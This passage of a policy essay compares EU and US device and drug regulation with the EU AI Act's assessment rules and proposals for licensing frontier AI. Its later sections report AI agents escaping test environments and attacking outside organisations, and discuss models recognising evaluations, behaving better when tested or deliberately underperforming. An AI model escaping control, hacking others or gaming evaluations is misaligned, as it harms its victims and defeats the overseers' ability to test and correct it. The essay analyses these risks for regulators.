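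Full approval doesn't prevent later failures. In a recent American study of high-risk devices, 35% of the devices had been recalled by July 2025, and 10% had been subject to the most serious class of recall, according to RAPS.

Hwang and colleagues' study still improves on the earlier evidence. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, found only one direct comparison of European and American recalls. A consulting firm had produced that comparison with money from AdvaMed, the American device manufacturers' association.

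### How much testing is worth requiring

Recalls mostly catch devices that fail badly, so they reveal little about devices that are safe but work less well than the alternatives. Grennan and Town (2019) studied this problem in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, using coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. Notified bodies accepted smaller and cheaper trials.

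The study covers purchases from 2004 to 2013 by 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

| | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of stents on the market | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 20% | 86% |
| Median number of patients, where published | 280 | 1,313 |
| Median length of trials, where published | 19 months | 28 months |

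European doctors had far more stents to choose from than American doctors and got new ones an average of ten months earlier. Most of the European products never reached the United States, but those that didn't made up only 23% of the stents used in Europe.

To find out whether the American trials were useful, Grennan and Town compared stents on sale in Europe that were in American trials at the time with those that weren't. Over about two years, doctors used the stents in trials more, and the differences in use between these products narrowed. Neither change occurred for the other stents. European doctors were probably learning from the American trials. For example, CoStar, a stent with promising early results, lost much of its European market when a large trial found it less effective than its competitors.

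The researchers also looked at the balloons doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar requirements in Europe and the United States. As expected, they found no sign of the same learning. They also found practically no evidence that doctors learned from using stents outside a trial, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which results.

Grennan and Town then built a model to estimate the best length of trial. Doctors learn more from a longer trial, but it delays the product. In one version of the model, that delay is the only drawback, and every manufacturer still enters the market. In the other, each extra month of trials also costs the manufacturer an assumed $1.6 million, and a manufacturer stays out of the market if its expected profit wouldn't cover the cost of the trials.

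The first months of extra testing help most. With European testing alone, the model estimates that a stent is worth on average $560 less than the doctor expected, because doctors tend to choose products they have overestimated. Another 12 months of trials reduce this gap to $348, and 12 more to $252.

In the model, the total benefit to patients and manufacturers is greatest when trials last 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required, which would raise the total by 3.9% to 6.3%. The American requirements were close to this optimum.

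Europe needed less extra testing as long as it could learn from American trials. With those trials taken into account, the best extension was 6 to 13 months and the gain was only 1.0% to 2.7%. Europe would have lost 6.4% if the United States had dropped its extra requirements, because European patients were benefiting from the trials they required.

These results depend heavily on the product. If trials cost five times as much, no extra testing would be worthwhile in the version where manufacturers can give up. The gain would almost disappear if new stents varied half as much in quality, and would be 10% to 13% if they varied twice as much. Good monitoring after sale could also replace some testing. If it were free and as informative as a trial, no extra premarket trials would be necessary and the total benefit could rise by up to 18%.

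The study has important limits. It infers the quality of a stent mainly from doctors' choices, which is reasonable for heart specialists who follow the research but less so for general practitioners. It also doesn't account for how stricter rules might affect early research. Because both systems required safety testing, it can't measure the value of that testing.

### Peltzman and the 1962 drug law

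An older American study reached a much less favourable conclusion about testing. Since 1938, US companies had needed to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove that the drugs worked, and gave the FDA more control over trials.

In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman compared drugs introduced before and after the change. An average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active substance) reached the market each year from 1951 to 1962, and an average of 16 from 1963 to 1970.

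Peltzman concluded that the law had done more harm than good. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, he found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs less common. He estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also considered the benefit of preventing another disaster like thalidomide.

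The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the American law. Pharmaceutical research also became less productive in the United Kingdom, where the law did not apply, although the decline was smaller. The law therefore probably caused only part of the American decline. The Cato Institute reports that by 1976 a new drug cost 10 to 20 times as much to develop as in the early 1960s, far more than the doubling Peltzman attributed to the law.

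Another objection is that Peltzman relied on the choices of doctors and patients to judge whether drugs worked, but patients often can't tell whether a medicine cured them. Reason magazine expected the FDA's defenders to attack his work on this point. They had some evidence, because the 1962 law also led to a review of older drugs, which eventually found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

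McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) also commented on the paper in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, and Peltzman replied. Both pieces appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published the original paper.

Peltzman's findings and those of Grennan and Town may both be right, since they concern different products and periods. More testing can be worthwhile for stents even if the 1962 law required too much of drug companies.

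*Peltzman Revisited* adds two more recent cases. When the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and the benefit to consumers outweighed the damage to innovation. The paper also estimates that approving Covid-19 vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. In a pandemic, each month of delay can cause many deaths, so *D* is far larger than for another version of an existing stent.

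### Faster reviews and safety

Legislators can also reduce delay by giving an agency deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, in return for a commitment to finish 90% of reviews on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. Congress later reduced the 12-month limit to ten months.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later (Harvard News Office, 2008). The FDA then found errors in their data. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's strongest safety warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The original figures were 14%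 and 3%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data and found that approvals clustered before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Among 337 new drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the strongest kind and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

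Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more problems, with or without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for factors such as the disease and the number of earlier drugs for it. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that Carpenter's team still left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had a reason to defend its record, but the agency had been right about errors in the 2008 data.

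Year-end approvals provide a better comparison, because how hard a drug is to review shouldn't depend on the time of year. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li studied approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that regulators gave 18.6% of approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in these rushes had more serious side effects, including deaths, but did not appear more novel or harder to review.

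Cohen and co-authors estimate that rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. However, they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they don't conclude that the rush does more harm than good. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may bring a net benefit. Cohen and co-authors suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year or re-examining some of the drugs approved in busy periods, which would address the rush without slowing every review.

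Less visibly, slow review may also discourage drug development. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, summarises an analysis of drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, which found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA took longer to review applications.

### The reviewer or the evidence

Anyone arguing for an agency needs to show that it would make better decisions than a notified body from the same evidence. None of these studies tests that directly.

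| Comparison | Reviewer | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU-first and US-first devices (Hwang and colleagues) | Different | Different |
| European stents in and outside American trials (Grennan and Town) | Notified bodies for both | Different |
| American drugs before and after 1962 (Peltzman) | FDA for both | Different |
| Drugs approved near a deadline and at other times (Carpenter and colleagues) | FDA for both | Same |

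Legislators could require larger trials and still leave notified bodies to assess them. The MDR moved in this direction, although a shortage of notified bodies then caused delays. An agency can also accept weak evidence. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device monitoring, notes that even for premarket approval, the FDA requires only a minority of manufacturers to run randomised, blinded and controlled trials.

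The reviewer's role is also hard to separate from the quality of the evidence. Grennan and Town point out that the FDA helps design the trials of high-risk devices and checks that companies run them properly. Trials outside that process often lack the same safeguards. If so, part of the value of the American stent trials came from the agency's involvement, and a notified body that only asked for more patients might not get equally good evidence.

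The Gujarat experiment tested private auditors' incentives while keeping the required measurements the same, but it didn't include a public agency. The expert panels for devices do read the same files as notified bodies, but they mostly read the difficult ones.

Regulators could run a fairer test by giving the same random sample of files to an agency and several notified bodies, without telling any of them what the others had decided. Some files could contain deliberate flaws, as the journalists' fictitious hip did. The share of flaws each reviewer found would directly estimate *d*, and the share of sound files it rejected would estimate *f*.

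## How the AI Act assesses high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats AI systems and AI models differently. A system is a complete product, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, while a model is the trained component inside it. Companies must assess high-risk systems before selling them, and they usually do this themselves. General-purpose models need no assessment by an outside body before release, but the Commission supervises their providers.

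### Which systems are high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws covering products from toys to aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law provides for assessment of the product by an outside body. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans usually qualifies.

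Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A company can decide that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, unless the system profiles people. The company must record its reasons before sale and register the system, but no authority has to agree. Notified bodies can similarly exempt medical devices from expert review, but under the AI Act the company itself decides.

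The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. As under the New Approach, standards supply the technical detail.

### Who does the assessment

Article 43 determines who checks a system against these requirements.

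| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, with standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, without complete standards or without full use of them | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |
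| Products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever the sector's law names, under that sector's requirements |

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the only procedure is "internal control", the Act's term for self-assessment. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Companies selling software that ranks job applicants or assesses asylum claims follow this procedure, which is much the same as the one for electrical appliances such as kettles.

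Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they were limiting outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety rather than of the different risks in Annex III. This is another example of institutional inheritance, since legislators did not require assessors who did not yet exist. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament and the Council could block the change. Replacing self-assessment with an agency's approval would need new legislation.

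Biometric systems include software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive characteristics or infers their emotions from their faces or voices. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an official guide to the provision, explains that a provider of these systems must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it doesn't apply them fully. Outside assessment could therefore become less common as standards improve. Relying on standards in this way is normal for products such as toys, but it assumes that a company can judge its own compliance once a committee has written down what to measure.

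The provider can normally choose its notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority must act as the notified body, according to *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that part of the Act. For police systems this is usually the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

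This puts a public authority in charge of an assessment before use, but only under the notified-body procedure. A supplier that follows complete standards can still assess a police system itself. The authority would also supervise the system later, so if it found a fault, it might have to admit that its own assessment had missed it, as car authorities did before 2020.

### Products that contain AI

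Annex I has two sections that work very differently. Section A now lists 11 New Legislative Framework laws on products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products, and the existing product assessment covers those requirements. For example, a notified body that examines an AI medical device must examine the device's training data and human oversight as well as its clinical evidence. It can run its own tests if the manufacturer's are inadequate and, as a last resort, ask for access to the model itself.

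Adding AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. The European Union clarified this in Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. If a product's own law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, but must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

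Section B covers the sectors in which public authorities already approve products, such as aircraft, trains and cars. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to these sectors. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes each sector's rules, as EASA is doing for aviation, and the existing authorities keep their role. Legislators preserved public approval where it already existed but did not extend it to other AI systems.

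The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, mainly to avoid overlapping rules. Machinery follows the product-safety procedure and needs no agency approval, so Section B no longer contains only sectors that require public authorisation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

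The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move those products to Section B too. Notified bodies would still assess most medical AI, because device law already requires it, but the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply directly. How much protection patients lose, if any, depends on what the Commission adds to device law and how soon. The machinery amendment has a deadline meant to prevent a gap, and a similar deadline would be sensible for devices. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

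Even for products that stay in Section A, the Commission must identify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because the product's own law already provides equal protection. Under the amendment, these limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

### Why the rules are late

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

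The European Union gave two main reasons. The standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Applying the rules anyway would have raised costs for companies that did not yet know how to comply. For example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy means little to a small software company without guidance on how to measure it.

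The delay shows a weakness in using the New Approach for a new technology. Legislators can adopt essential requirements in a few years, but companies have trouble applying them until a committee has agreed on the details. In the meantime, an AI agency could have written conditions for individual systems, as EASA does for unusual aircraft. But it would also have needed time to hire experts, and the first applicants might have waited longer than companies that assess themselves.

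A company that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant new date can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without having been assessed. Software changes more often than pacemakers do, so this exemption will probably matter less than the one for older medical devices, but it gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

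Notified bodies that already assess Section A products can assess high-risk AI under their existing designation if national authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must still apply for a separate AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Companies and notified bodies can use a single application where the product's law provides for one. This should reduce the risk of repeating the MDR's bottleneck.

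Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, identify regulatory blind spots and examine how the assignment of procedures affects the requirements that assessment bodies must meet. This effect matters, for example, under the temporary arrangement, which lets a body with long experience of lifts or medical devices assess AI after a narrower check than a full AI designation requires.

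### The AI Office's premarket assessments

Regulation 2026/1744 also made the AI Office responsible, under the new Article 75(1e), for assessing and testing certain high-risk systems before sale. The provision covers few systems, and the Office won't carry out the assessments itself, so its role is more limited than that of a licensing agency.

Article 75(1) first limits the Office to two kinds of systems. One kind is built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The other is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

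The regulation excludes from the first group products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also excludes certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Article 75(1e) then applies only to systems that need outside assessment under Article 43. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need that assessment.

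The table applies these rules to a company that has developed its own general-purpose model and uses it in several products.

| The company's product | Does Article 75(1e) apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | No | The company assesses it itself |
| Software that detects tumours | No | Medical devices are in Annex I |
| Controller for an electricity grid | No | The rules exclude critical infrastructure |
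| Tool that infers shoppers' emotions, with standards applied in full | Only if the company opts for outside assessment | It can choose self-assessment |
| The same tool, without complete standards | Yes | It needs outside assessment |

If a different company built the shopping tool on the same model, the AI Office would not be responsible unless the tool was part of a very large platform. That company would choose a notified body instead. Two identical tools could therefore be subject to different procedures, depending on whether the company that built the tool also owns the model.

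The remaining systems are mainly biometric systems from companies with their own general-purpose models, plus biometric systems on very large platforms. The exclusion for Annex I products covers only the first group, so a symptom checker that counts as a medical device might come under Article 75(1e) if a company built it into a very large search engine. The regulation does not specify how the medical device procedure would then work.

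For these few systems, the Commission must have notified bodies carry out the assessment on its behalf. It can withdraw the task immediately from a body that performs it badly. The company applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

As in the medicines procedure, the Commission has formal responsibility and relies on another organisation's expertise. But public regulators assess medicines and aircraft, whereas the examiner under Article 75(1e) will usually be a private company that also competes for ordinary certification work.

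Still, the provision corrects a weakness of the usual notified-body procedure. The Commission, rather than the manufacturer, selects the examiner, so a body can't win these customers by being lenient. Article 75(1e) lacks the fixed fees and random back-checks of the Gujarat experiment, but the Commission can withdraw the work, which gives examiners some reason to be careful. If the arrangement works for biometrics, legislators could extend it to other systems without creating a new agency.

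The AI Office has a much larger role after a system is sold. Its powers cover all systems in both groups, including those providers assess themselves. It can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU, order changes and impose fines. National authorities can ask it to investigate, and it must answer within four months. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

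### Product law and risks to rights

Many of the harms that Annex III addresses occur without an accident. A hiring tool can discriminate even when it works exactly as its maker intended, and a welfare system can wrongly deny someone benefits without endangering anyone's safety. Legal scholars have questioned whether a method developed for toys and boilers can prevent these harms.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that standards organisations, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have since argued that the Act's combination of product safety and rights protection serves rights poorly, because techniques for controlling physical hazards do not transfer easily to protecting rights.

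Engineers can measure whether a hiring tool selects equal numbers of men and women, or whether it is equally accurate for both, but choosing which to require is a legal and political decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 60 men and 40 women. If a standard required equal numbers, the tool would have to select 50 of each, rejecting ten qualified men and accepting ten unqualified women. If the standard required equal accuracy instead, the tool could pass while reproducing whatever disadvantage had left fewer women qualified.

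The risk also depends heavily on how the customer uses the system. An employer might treat a system's ranking of applicants as one piece of advice, or reject everyone below a certain score without looking at their applications. The Act deals with this partly by giving duties to organisations that use high-risk systems. Public bodies and some banks and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using certain systems, though no authority has to approve the assessment.

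Product law does have advantages here. Rejected applicants rarely know that software caused the rejection, let alone why, so few victims are likely to sue. By Shavell's reasoning, that favours regulation over liability alone. The Act makes the company document its data and tests before anyone is harmed, and bodies that protect equality or other rights can obtain those records through the market surveillance authority. Discrimination and data protection law still apply.

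The scholars' criticism is therefore strongest against self-assessment and private standards, and weaker against having premarket requirements at all. A public agency would also have to choose between kinds of equality. It could explain its choice openly and answer for it in court more readily than a standards committee, but it could not foresee how every employer would use the tool.

### General-purpose models: notice instead of permission

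A general-purpose model doesn't carry a CE mark, and no notified body certifies it. If a company builds a high-risk system on the model, only the system has to go through the conformity assessment in Article 43.

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause in the EU, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack.

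The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Running together, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second could do that many in about 12 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

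The notice may reach the Commission before the model is finished, but the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety and security chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories promise to write a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and the company's tests and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also describes the work of external evaluators or explains why the company didn't use any.

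The company must normally give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. It can send the full version up to 15 working days later if it has supplied an interim report and the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The report's content resembles that of the file a company submits to EMA or EASA. But the company, not the regulator, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Office might not read the full explanation until the model has millions of users.

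The code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on it to show compliance, but European Union legislators noted in 2026 that it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main powers. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

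The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This would work best for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access. A recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Checks before release are therefore more valuable for downloadable models than for those a company can still control.

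*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before release. The Commission could then examine a particularly worrying model early, but a company can still release a model that nobody has evaluated.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that there were more than thirty recipients and that some questions concerned copyright and training data.

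The most serious inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

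OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

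In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the two companies' replies and had only requested information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission had not announced any fine, restriction or recall of a model. Four months is too short to judge the new powers, but the Commission learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them, and it began its inquiries after the damage had occurred.

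Staff numbers may limit how many models the AI Office can examine closely. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people worked on AI safety. In July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) described a new team of 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. EMA has roughly 900 staff. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

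The Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and it held a special meeting in October about models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Like the expert panels for medical devices, it advises but cannot stop a release.

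It is also unclear whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, and more staff would not settle that. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who think this exempts the tests. But the Act also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale in some form when it escaped. If it was not, the Commission would have to argue that a law that mainly regulates placing products on the market also covers what a company does with an unreleased model.

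## Whether frontier AI should need a licence

Under the AI Act, a company can release a very capable model without anyone's permission. A licence would require an authority's approval first. Since 2023, researchers have proposed licences for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 the US government began to exercise something close to a licensing power, although no law had created one.

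### The proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, starts from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. The paper calls for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that governments know what companies are building, and for some means of enforcement. One option is licensing, which could cover a model's release and possibly its development.

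The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further the same year in *Safe before sale*, which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop based on the FDA's oversight of medical products. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before selling it, and the regulator would examine the evidence directly, with help from independent evaluators. Compulsory industry fees would pay for the work, as they do at EMA.

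Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale focus on high-risk systems rather than frontier models. In a 2024 article, they propose making high-risk systems unlawful by default. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would have to prove in advance that the tool is accurate, doesn't discriminate or manipulate people, and serves a legitimate purpose. This would extend the burden of proof that medicine companies carry to fundamental rights.

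Who should do the testing is a separate question. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares auditing in nine regulated industries and recommends that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and companies' safety claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's security and management, and run tests that only need the model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

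### What approval needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of the FDA's deadlines, has examined whether the agency's method would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes the company run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may continue. The two parts strengthen each other, because the company follows the regulator's testing methods to get approval and the regulator can justify its decision with the results.

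Agency authorisation suits medicines unusually well. A molecule is well defined, and the companies that develop new ones are few enough for a regulator to know. Doctors have studied the main dangers, such as liver damage, for decades and can estimate their probability. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funders and statisticians, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Companies also have a reason to behave well towards the regulator, because they will soon need its approval for their next product.

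Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI met these conditions poorly. They thought the greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they did not conclude that approval is impossible. The first general American drug law, in 1906, let the government remove products from sale but not block them beforehand. Premarket review followed in the 1930s, after pharmacology and statistics had improved and a crisis had created demand for it.

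On that view, the AI Act's reporting duties could be an early stage of stricter regulation. But waiting is risky, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, because the most severe harm might come before regulators have learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

### One model or many

A licensing law must define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, and critics have found such definitions both too wide and too narrow. The bigger problem is that a model's risk can change after training. Developers and customers can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or connect it to other software. A model that is fairly harmless as a chatbot might be dangerous as an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords.

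This also makes evidence harder to combine. The experiences of 5,000 patients who take the same molecule can be pooled to learn about that molecule, but an incident involving one customer's modified model may reveal little about the original.

Aviation is a better precedent here than medicines. EASA sorts design changes into minor and major. An AI authority could license a model together with its safeguards and the tools it may use. Giving the model a new tool would then count as a change.

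Someone would still have to decide which changes are major, and Boeing's description of MCAS shows how badly a company can get this wrong. For AI, test results would be a more reliable guide than the company's description. Suppose a licensed model completes 30 of 100 independent hacking tasks. An updated version that completes 33 may be no more capable, since chance alone could produce a difference of about 13 tasks. A version that completes 55 is almost certainly better at hacking, even if the company calls the update minor.

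The authority would need to compare each update with the version it licensed, rather than with the previous update. Otherwise ten small updates could add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed, much as the Boeing 737 changed gradually over half a century.

### What a test can prove

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will measure, such as survival after two years. Some AI risks have a reasonable equivalent to an endpoint. To assess hacking, evaluators can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into. They can't let someone build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they have to measure separate steps or ask questions that require similar knowledge. Evaluators have no agreed measure for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

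Medicines regulators also accept substitutes for the outcome they care about. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in some fields regulators approve most new drugs based on measures such as tumour growth or blood sugar. But doctors can check later whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Nobody can check whether a test score predicts an AI catastrophe until one has happened, though near misses would provide some evidence.

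Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case from that year, involving a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff began using the model, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. An authority relying on the original tests might well have approved the model.

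A further problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

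A language model could learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to recognise a laboratory. Medicines don't have this problem, because a drug affects a patient's liver in the same way whether or not a trial is under way. The remedy for cars is to test them under conditions the manufacturer can't predict, and this would help with AI too. Evaluators could base tests on records of real work, study the model's internal workings and keep checking its behaviour after release.

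Even so, test results would support a refusal better than an approval. If a model breaks into a simulated power station, the authority knows it has the skill. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, but the evaluators may also have prompted it poorly, or it may have deliberately underperformed.

### Who could examine the models

Notified bodies had long experience of medical devices, but outside the AI companies, only a few specialist firms and government institutes have comparable experience of frontier models. A private certification system would therefore have to recruit and train its examiners too.

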